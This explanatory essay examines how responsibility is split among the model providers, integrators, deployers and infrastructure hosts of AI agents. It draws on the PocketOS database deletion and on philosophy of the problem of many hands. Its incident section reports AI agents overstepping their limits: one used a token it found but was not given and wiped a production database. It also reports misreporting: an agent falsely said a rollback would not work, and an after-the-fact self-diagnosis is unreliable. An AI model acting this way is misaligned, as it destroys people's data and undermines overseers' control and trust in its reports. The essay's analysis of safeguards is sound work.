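# Responsibility gaps among the model providers, integrators and deployers of AI agents

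## Who owns the parts of an AI agent, and what is a responsibility gap?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it. For example, an agent can cancel a traveller's hotel room, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, and handle bookings and payments. One company rarely makes and runs every part of an agent. More often, one company trains the model, a second builds the software that lets it act, and a third uses the finished agent with its own customers and accounts.

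This division of labour can leave responsibility gaps. Everyone may agree that somebody should test an agent after a change of model, but no company in the chain is both able and expected to do it. Or an agent may cause damage for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The difficulty is older than AI. When many people or organisations contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may "become so diffuse as to lose its bite". Agents make the problem harder because there is often no person at the last step. As *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes, chatbots tend to cause harm when somebody acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

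### The parts, and a travel company that uses them

In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. In its example, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads photographs of the receipts, works out the steps and chooses each action. The harness holds the instructions and limits, such as a rule to flag any expense over $100. The tools are services such as the company's expense software, without which the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can access. The agent repeatedly plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to look up the company's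 policy.

Anthropic concludes that a well-trained model does not make a safe agent if the harness is badly configured or a tool is too permissive. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the other layers. But the claim hardly depends on Anthropic's word, since a model cannot cancel a booking unless someone has given it the means to do so.

"Scaffold" is another word for the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as "the software scaffolding around a model". It includes the instructions, memory, tools, permissions and the loop that runs the model. A tool that connects an agent to a payment system is part of the scaffold, but the payment system itself usually belongs to somebody else, who may not know that a request came from an agent. Only seven of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had published, stable technical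 identifiers that a website could use to verify them.

The booking agent Eva is a real example of who owns the parts of an AI agent. It handles hotel, flight and car bookings by chat and voice for Engine, a business travel company with more than a million travellers, according to Salesforce's *Engine Powers Seamless Travel Experiences with Agentforce and Slack* (2026). Salesforce's *Engine resolves 50% of chat requests with agentic service* describes how Eva handles a cancellation. When a customer asks to cancel, the software looks up who they are, what they have booked and what they have authority to change. A language model then generates the response, and Eva sends a request to Engine's booking platform, which makes the change and logs it. Eva passes complicated cases to a human, along with the conversation history.

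Several companies were behind that cancellation. Salesforce supplies Agentforce, the platform Eva runs on, and its consultants connected Eva to the booking systems. Amazon supplies the language models through Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Salesforce's account does not name the model Eva uses. NeuraFlash, part of Accenture, helped launch the voice version. Engine owns the booking platform, deals with the travellers, monitors Eva's performance on Salesforce's dashboards and can change the agent's logic within a day when performance dips. Salesforce wrote the account as a success story for other buyers, so it includes no accidents and does not cover who would deal with one.

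Four names cover most of these positions. The model provider trains the underlying model and offers it to others. The integrator, mostly Salesforce in Eva's case, builds the scaffold and supplies the finished agent. The deployer, here Engine, puts the agent to work on its own tasks, data and accounts. A tool or infrastructure supplier is a company whose service the agent acts on. Engine owns the system Eva acts on, so a consumer product is a better example of this last role. Mindtrip (2026) launched a flight-booking agent that gets its flights and bookings from the travel technology company Sabre and its checkout from PayPal.

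Eva is fairly typical. Staufer and colleagues found that the leading American AI companies and the Chinese developers run their own models, while most other agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They compare three products in detail. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, runs the scaffold of its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the customer. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that acts for its user, has direct access to the environment in which it works. All three companies have little control over the outside services their agents use. Staufer and colleagues write that companies with business platforms like HubSpot's cannot foresee every use, and that their customers cannot inspect the model. Their evidence is public documentation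 up to the end of 2025, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments, so private contracts may cover some of the gaps they describe.

### Several roles in one company, several names for one role

These are roles, and a company can hold more than one. OpenAI is both model provider and integrator for ChatGPT Agent, as Anthropic is for its programming agent, Claude Code. A bank that builds an agent on someone else's model and runs it in-house is both integrator and deployer. Engine is a deployer but also partly an integrator, because it can rewrite Eva's logic. Two companies can also share one role. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a company that trains another company's model further on its own data, in which case both count as the model's developers. European regulators read the EU's AI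 Act similarly. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that one actor can hold several of the Act's roles at once. Under the Act's definition, as reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a "downstream provider" may build its system on its own model or another company's.

The names of the roles cause more confusion than the overlaps. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) identify three roles in the AI Act: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. The system's provider is therefore usually the integrator. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find this terminology unhelpful because they want a word for the companies that adapt a developer's model for the business that finally uses it. They call those companies "deployers" and the business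 the "user". The instruction "the deployer must test the agent" therefore applies to Engine under the Act's definition, but to Salesforce under Reed and colleagues' definition.

Other sources divide the chain into more roles. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates companies that supply agent platforms from those that build applications on them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds data providers and a class of intermediaries that have no direct contact with the end user. The matches below are approximate.

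| Name used here | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Hopkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | provider of a general-purpose AI model | developer | model developer | model developer | model provider |
| Integrator | provider of an AI system | deployer | system deployer | platform provider; system provider or app developer | intermediary or user-facing entity |
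| Deployer | deployer | user | user, or system deployer if it runs the agent for its own customers | deployer | user-facing entity or user |
| Tool or infrastructure supplier | none of the three main roles | no separate name | third party or compute provider | tooling provider | infrastructure provider |

Even the meaning of "agent" varies. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agent is only the coordinating wrapper, and the model and tools are outside services that it calls. The paper gives the agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the end user from harm, and gives the end user "final responsibility" for having used the whole chain. Since both can't be last in the same sense, the paper must be using "responsibility" in two senses.

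### Three things called responsibility

It does at least three. Suppose a company has reserved forty hotel rooms for a conference and its travel manager asks Eva to cancel three of them. Eva cancels all forty, the hotel resells the rooms, and the staff arrive to find no beds. (The accident is invented, though Salesforce does list cancelling a few rooms from a larger reservation among Eva's tasks.)

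Before the accident, someone ought to have tested partial cancellations, or made Eva ask before it cancelled more than a handful of rooms. Responsibility in this sense is a duty to act beforehand. There is a gap when no one both knows that the duty is theirs and has the information, access and authority to carry it out. A contract that requires Engine to check the model's behaviour does not close the gap if Engine never learns when the model changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself transfer responsibility for layers that the company cannot control.

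Answerability here concerns who must explain an accident afterwards and who deserves blame for it. There is an answerability gap when no one can fairly answer for the harm. This is easy to imagine because the companies in the chain know different things. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limits of their models but not how people will use them, while the business deploying them knows the use but may not know the limits. The model provider may never have considered block bookings. Salesforce may have tested every case its customers described, and Engine may have trusted a platform with a good record. Philosophers dispute whether a harm can have many contributors and no one to blame.

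The third thing is legal liability, the obligation to pay. A liability gap exists when a victim is left with a loss because the law requires no one else to bear it, or no one who can afford to. "Responsibility gap" without further qualification means one of the other two gaps.

Closing one gap need not close the others. For example, a rule could require Engine to compensate travellers for every mistaken cancellation, whatever the cause. If the cause was a model update that the provider released overnight and Engine had no means of detecting, Engine would still have to pay the stranded staff. But it would be odd to blame Engine for a fault it could not have prevented, and nobody would yet be responsible for testing the agent after a model update, so the next update could cause the same fault.

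Even when there is no gap in the duty, the travellers may not be fully compensated. Salesforce might accept the duty to test every update, do the job well, and miss a failure so rare that no reasonable test would have caught it. Under a rule that requires fault, the travellers may then go unpaid. Or Salesforce might skip the test and admit it, so fault would be clear, but a clause in the contract could cap what it owes.

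Shavit and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, and the user could have declined to give the agent purchasing power. Because all four could have acted to prevent the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues concede that, in the worst case, a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm will be held responsible. They still want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to take precautions.

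Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole regulatory burden on one party, which would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They want burdens to match what each party knows and can do, whereas the opposing position is mainly about making sure somebody has an incentive to take precautions. The two positions are closer than they look, because an incentive does little good if it falls on a company that can neither fix the fault nor press anyone else to fix it. Identifying such cases requires knowing what the precautions are.

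### The safety duties

A safety duty is a task that someone ought to do to prevent harm from an agent or to limit it. Eight of them cover most of the ground:

- Testing the whole agent, before release and after any change to the model, scaffold or tools. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools properly. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents, though a company may test and keep quiet about it.
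- Limiting access to the tools and data the task requires. IMDA prefers a control that puts a tool out of the agent's reach to an instruction asking the model not to use it.
- Confirming irreversible actions with a person, for example deletions, payments and outgoing messages. Agents on HubSpot's platform require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.
- Monitoring what the agent does once it is at work. Engine's dashboards for Eva track success rates by topic and customer satisfaction, among other things. A wrong cancellation that no one had yet noticed might well look like a success on both.
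- Passing on warnings, in both directions. Integrators depend on model providers for information about a model's limitations, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and model providers cannot foresee every risk that appears once a model is inside a particular agent. They need to hear from the companies that see it there.
- Stopping the agent. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously had none. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.
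- Repairing the damage and the fault behind it. Hopkins and colleagues separate halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Finding new rooms for the stranded staff corrects the harm; the software that cancelled the old ones still needs fixing.
- Reporting what happened to the people it affected, and to companies or authorities in a position to prevent a repeat. If Engine quietly rebooks the rooms, another travel company running the same software has no reason to check its own agent.

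## What happened when an agent deleted a company's database, and whose duty was it to prevent that?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Anthropic trained the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, supplied the scaffold. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, the cloud host that stored the database, was the infrastructure supplier. Most information about the accident comes from Railway and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who both have an interest in defending themselves.

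Journalists had trouble working out which company owned Cursor. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates it, while Leib (2026) described it as Railway's product in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It mentions Railway's software but gives Railway itself no role, although Railway was the company that changed its product within days.

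Outlets also disagree about the date, which was almost certainly Friday 24 April. Leib implies Saturday 25 April, but Crane wrote on X that Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

### Nine seconds, then two days

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes to the software before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details were not the ones the system expected. The agent tried to fix the problem itself instead of stopping to report it, and deleted a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files.

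To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents to show that it has permission to act. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, according to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when insurers can cover losses caused by AI. The agent sent the token, with a single command to delete the volume, to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, the one PocketOS's customers were using. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

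The deletion also erased the backups PocketOS knew about, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental businesses could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent hours helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. It came about two days after the accident, although Railway had a usable copy all along. Much of the damage to the rental businesses came from the delay in putting Crane in touch with someone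 who could restore the data.

### The founder's account and Railway's

Crane blames Railway's design more than the agent. He says Railway's tokens had blanket permissions across environments, its API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, and Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data.

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens did exist. A customer could limit a token to one workspace or one project, and within a project to one environment. OAuth also lets outside applications act for a user with specific permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more power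 than the work required.

Crane was therefore wrong if he meant that Railway offered nothing narrower. But Abdelwahab says only that workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, not that they restrict which actions it can perform there. A token for managing PocketOS's live domains might have needed access to production anyway, and so might still have been able to delete the production volume.

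The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane pointed to a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. He says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, which leaves it unclear whether PocketOS's own backups were gone or only hidden. Either way, PocketOS could not see the backups that weekend, so it could not restore them.

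According to Railway, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion made through the API took effect at once. This difference is the most damaging fact for Railway. Cooper called the API endpoint a "legacy endpoint". Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, and now delays the deletion of backups too.

Cooper also called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. According to Crane, the agent went looking and found the token without anyone granting it. Still, PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it.

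### The agent's "confession"

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an answer from its training and the conversation so far, which here included a question from someone who had just lost his database. Live Science noted that agents can also be sycophantic, and Futurism cautioned that Crane's account leans heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

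Railway confirms the parts of the reply about the token and the command. The "guess" cannot be confirmed in this way, because the model could have produced the same sentence whatever had led to the command.

There are other reasons to distrust an agent's account of its own accident. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how reliable such accounts are by running agents built on small open models on the databases of an invented shop. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable report, usually because it reached its turn limit first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied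 the change. These rates may not carry over to Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, but a record of commands and approvals would be better evidence than any model's own account.

### What each owner could have done

Anthropic had seen this kind of behaviour before. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it describes an internal trial in which the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and could not. Without asking the user, the model searched for an access token and used one it recognised as somebody else's. In another case it used a Slack token it had found on the computer. Anthropic also reports that, across over a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, including with commands that would wipe data volumes.

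These findings are compatible because a model can be more careful on average and still occasionally take a token nobody gave it. Anthropic disclosed the token incidents on page 95 of the system card. It is not public whether anyone at Cursor or PocketOS read that page and changed anything because of it. Anthropic could not have known about a stray token in PocketOS's files. In its own coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic supplements the model's caution with read-only permissions by default, according to its *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. That safeguard is in the scaffold, which in PocketOS's case belonged to Cursor.

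Cursor had a safeguard that should have applied. Cursor's *Agent Security*, a guide from October 2025, tells users that any terminal command requires approval by default and recommends that they review every one. Users can let the agent run commands without approval if they accept the risk. They can also list commands that need none, though Cursor did not consider that list a security control. The deletion was a terminal command, so either someone approved it, PocketOS had loosened the default, or Cursor's safeguard failed. Crane's post points to earlier reports of Cursor's agents ignoring users' rules, but it does not say which setting was on. That is the most important fact missing from the public record, because it would shift much of the blame between Cursor and PocketOS.

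Cursor has since changed the default. According to its *LLM safety and controls*, from version 3.6 Cursor runs pre-approved commands, isolates others where it can, and has a language model allow or block the rest. Cursor describes its approval modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The new default might have blocked the deletion, but it would also have made a person less likely to see the command.

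PocketOS says in its defence that it did what the vendors recommend, and Crane stresses that he was running a flagship model with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. But Leung and colleagues' scoring scheme does not count an instruction as a boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action, and they give PocketOS the lowest score, zero. They find the boundary unenforced in two places: the agent could reach the token, and the backups were stored alongside the data. Railway, PocketOS's supplier, designed the backup storage, so the score partly reflects Railway's choices.

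Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, is harsher on PocketOS, faulting it for using the agent on live infrastructure. That goes too far if Crane is right that the task was confined to staging and the token let the agent act outside it. Jacobs also criticizes the lack of independent backups, which is fair because PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another company.

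Railway knew that agents were using its platform and was promoting agents to its customers. But its API still carried out whatever a caller with a valid token requested, as it had for ordinary scripts. Abdelwahab writes that a human running a command "knows why they're running it", whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Crane similarly told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

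The table sets out the four positions. What each company assumed of the others is partly inference from its documents and public statements.

| Owner | Safeguard it could have supplied | What it could know | What it seems to have assumed of the others | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model provider) | A model that stops and asks when its credentials fail | That the model sometimes took tokens nobody had given it; not what was in PocketOS's files | Integrators and deployers would limit tools and access | Yes, had the model stopped this time; training cannot guarantee it |
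| Cursor (integrator) | Human approval of the command, or a firm block on it | The command and the approval setting; probably not what the volume held | Users would review every command, or accept the risk | Yes, if the reviewer understood the command; no, if they clicked through |
| PocketOS (deployer) | No powerful token within the agent's reach; a recent backup elsewhere | Which files the agent could read; with some effort, what the token allowed | Cursor would enforce the rules; Railway would keep backups safe | Removing the token: yes, unless the agent found another. Backup: no, but a shorter outage |
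| Railway (infrastructure supplier) | A delay on API deletions; tokens limited to one purpose | That API deletions were immediate and that agents used the platform; not the purpose of a particular call | Callers meant what they sent; customers chose suitable tokens | Delay: yes for the data, if someone noticed within 48 hours. Token: only if it could not delete the production volume |

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly. ABC News asked both companies for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet published a reply. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway restored the data.

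### Whose duty was it?

Railway has the weakest excuse for the missing delay. It knew about the danger, had already built a delay into its website, and was the only party that could add one to the API. A delay also works whether the caller is a careless engineer, a thief or an agent. Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That could also work, but it depends on the person paying attention, as Cursor's approvals do.

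Other accidents also support the case for safeguards that the agent cannot reach. Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS case with those at Replit and DataTalks.Club. At DataTalks.Club, an agent deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud and the database's automated snapshots in February 2026. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and a copy or rollback outside its reach saved the data.

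Their experiments support this, at least for backups. They ran scripts of 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, and the minimum backup setup from the vendors' documentation reversed every loss of the data they were tracking. Restricting the agent's permissions was less dependable, reducing losses on six of eight systems but clearly on only two, partly because restricted agents could still delete individual records. The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in the data. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, saw the password in 70 of the restricted trials and used it in 20 of them. Claude is evidently not the only model that uses credentials it finds, and restricting an agent's permissions achieves little if it can find credentials with broader ones.

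That key was PocketOS's responsibility, even if Railway had made it more powerful than PocketOS realised. A company that lets an agent read its files ought to know which credentials are in them. So at least two safety duties had a natural holder: Railway should have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS should have secured the key. Cursor's share depends on the approval setting, which is unknown. Anthropic's is the hardest to define, because it had found the tendency, reduced some related risks and published a warning, but the tendency remained. Because all four companies could have had a safeguard, each could also assume that another's would work.

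Replit could fix its problems more easily because it supplied both the agent and the platform the database ran on. After the 2025 deletion, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. For PocketOS, the same fixes are divided among three companies, because Cursor controls the agent's modes, Railway controls the rollbacks, and PocketOS controls which keys it leaves in its files.

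## Can many parties contribute to a harm and none be to blame?

Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps have in mind accidents in which investigators learn every fact and still find nobody who deserves blame. The PocketOS accident probably isn't one, because both Railway and PocketOS could have known better, and the blame is hard to divide mainly because one fact about Cursor's settings is unknown.

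Cases where no one is to blame call for a different remedy from cases where it is unclear who is to blame. Better logs would settle a dispute over who approved a command, but they would not help if the complete record showed that no one was at fault.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute to each decision. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge each official by what that person caused and chose.

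Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996 and returned to it with three co-authors in 2022. Their paper, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), summarises her argument that the problem arises on four levels at once. No one in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Several teams write its parts and often reuse parts written by others. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware. When something goes wrong, the most visible cause may be far from the decision that led to the failure.

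The 2022 paper adds a complication that applies directly to AI agents. Large companies release trained models for general use, and smaller companies put them to particular uses. A creator that was vague about a model's purpose may share the blame for later harms. The model is also the work of many people, so the problem of many hands arises within the provider as well as among the companies. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think engineers can address the difficulty of tracing these harms, so they seem to see it mostly as a problem of missing facts.

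Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly in a 2015 book. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, quotes their definition. In such a case, "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of the individuals can, so even complete evidence would not identify an individual to blame.

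In discussing Volkswagen's misconduct, Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* quotes an explanation of how a group could be responsible for a harm even when no member is. Part of the explanation is that each member may know too little to foresee a harm that someone with all the members' knowledge could foresee.

### How everyone can have an excuse

Most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to know what might follow, and been free to act otherwise. Blame also requires that the person did something wrong. A surgeon who chooses a risky operation, explains the risk and operates carefully may meet all three conditions when the patient dies, but does not deserve blame.

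Suppose a booking agent cancels forty hotel rooms instead of three after two changes made in the same week. The model provider releases an update that is better at most tasks but sometimes makes mistakes about which items in a long list the user chose. The integrator starts sending the model each group booking as one long list, which had worked perfectly with the old model. The deployer had tested the agent the week before. All three companies tested carefully, but nobody tested the new model with the new lists.

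Causation is clear here, because the rooms would have survived if either change had not been made. It becomes doubtful when safeguards depend on each other. Suppose a confirmation screen would have prevented the accident. The integrator had to write the code that requests it, the deployer had to display it in its app, and neither did. Each can truthfully say that doing its half alone would have made no difference.

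*Being implicated*, a paper on guilt over collective harms, describes a case with the same structure. A beam pins a man to the floor of his collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Lifting the beam would have taken two people, and the man dies. No passer-by's indifference explains the death by itself, yet it seems right to be indignant at all three. The fact that one party's effort would have failed is a poor excuse if that party had no good reason to withhold it.

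Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, reaches a similar result by amending the test for causation. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient cause. The integrator's failure would have been decisive if the deployer had built its half of the confirmation screen, so the deployer's failure does not excuse the integrator. Thompson likewise rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it worked for one person it would work for every possible substitute, and no one would be responsible. A model provider uses this excuse if it sells to a reckless customer because a competitor would have done so.

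Ignorance is a better excuse in the hotel case, since neither company knew about the other's change. But for Thompson, an executive can be to blame without foreseeing the particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable. Some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. Every company that builds on somebody else's model knows that the model will change, so the integrator's ignorance of this update excuses it only if it had no reasonable way of finding out.

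The deployer can say it had no control because it could neither inspect the model nor refuse the update. When officials say they had no choice, Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between two bad options, so we should ask what alternatives the deployer realistically had. A deployer that owns the booking platform could have capped how many rooms an agent can cancel at once.

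A genuine gap is most likely to concern wrongdoing. Suppose the cap would have blocked too many legitimate cancellations, the provider announced its update in the normal way, and everyone's testing met the industry standard. Then no company did anything wrong. But a single company that owned the model, the scaffold and the booking platform, and made both changes in one week without testing them together, would have been careless. When the same conduct is divided among three companies, none of them is careless, which comes very close to van de Poel and his co-authors' definition.

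The gap exists only because the standard for each company is so low. If careful integrators were expected to test the provider's latest update before releasing their own changes, this integrator would have fallen short and would deserve some blame. So this kind of gap in blame depends on a gap in duties, and filling the gap in duties would largely close it.

Known accidents tend to have many parties at fault rather than none. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, because any one person's failing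 might not have been fatal without the others. This does not mean that no one did anything wrong.

Thompson sees a difficulty even in cases like this, because after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the total can still seem far too small for the harm, as with an oil spill or a financial crisis. Leaving a token in a file is likewise a small fault compared with the loss of a company's database. But this remainder may not be a responsibility gap. A driver who glances at her phone may hurt nobody or kill a child, and we may think her equally careless either way. On that view, small faults sometimes do enormous damage without anyone else being to blame.

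### Machines that nobody can predict

The other argument for responsibility gaps doesn't depend on the number of parties. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we usually divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, a person who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

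Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they operate. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn in that building. The lift is not necessarily defective either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that no one can justly take responsibility for what such machines do, because no one has enough control over it. Society can either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

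Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it did not choose this target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Sparrow as arguing that using weapons for which nobody is responsible would undermine the principles of just war, so armies should not use them.

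Matthias's description fits today's agents imperfectly. He was writing about machines that change their own rules while they work. The model inside an agent generally stays the same between the provider's updates, even if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next. Agents are unpredictable mainly because they meet so many untested situations. But the manual still fails in the way he describes. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude sometimes used credentials nobody gave it, but PocketOS could not have learned from any document that it would do so on a particular Friday.

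### Is the gap real?

The obvious reply is that PocketOS could be responsible without knowing which day the harm would happen. A company that chooses to release or use a system it knows is unpredictable can be held responsible for that choice, even if it could not foresee the particular harm. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Danaher reports that most proposed solutions trace the machine's actions back to people in a similar way. Sven Nyholm, for example, compares the people who direct a machine to a supervisor, who can be responsible for what subordinates do without controlling each of their actions.

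Some philosophers, including Tigard (2021) in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher explains Tigard's reasoning, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for a harm to some human. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand that somebody answer for the harm was never legitimate. We don't speak of a responsibility gap when lightning strikes a house, even if the owner wants someone to blame.

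Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, who need to say more exactly when gaps occur and why we should worry about them. This is reasonable, because in many supposed examples somebody has bought or released a machine that nobody should have trusted with the task, and it's hard to see why the machine's autonomy should excuse them.

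Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there will be responsibility gaps but don't find them alarming. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and we accept that no one is to blame. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of AI, provided that the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

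Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but the dispute is over whether anyone can set such standards for systems whose behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users.

The objection is especially strong against the reply about knowingly releasing unpredictable systems, which works well when one company makes the choice. In a chain, the model provider releases an unpredictable model with a warning, the integrator adds some safeguards, and the deployer relies on both. Each knowingly accepts a risk, but that risk may be reasonable given what each expects the others to do. Military technology already has this problem. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) note that weapons manufacturers usually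 say the end user is responsible, while commanders may point to the weapon's limitations.

Tigard's dichotomy also does not cover the case of the hotel rooms. Ordinary care by a single owner would have prevented that accident, so it was unlike a lightning strike. When the conduct as a whole was careless, it is reasonable to be disappointed that no one is to blame.

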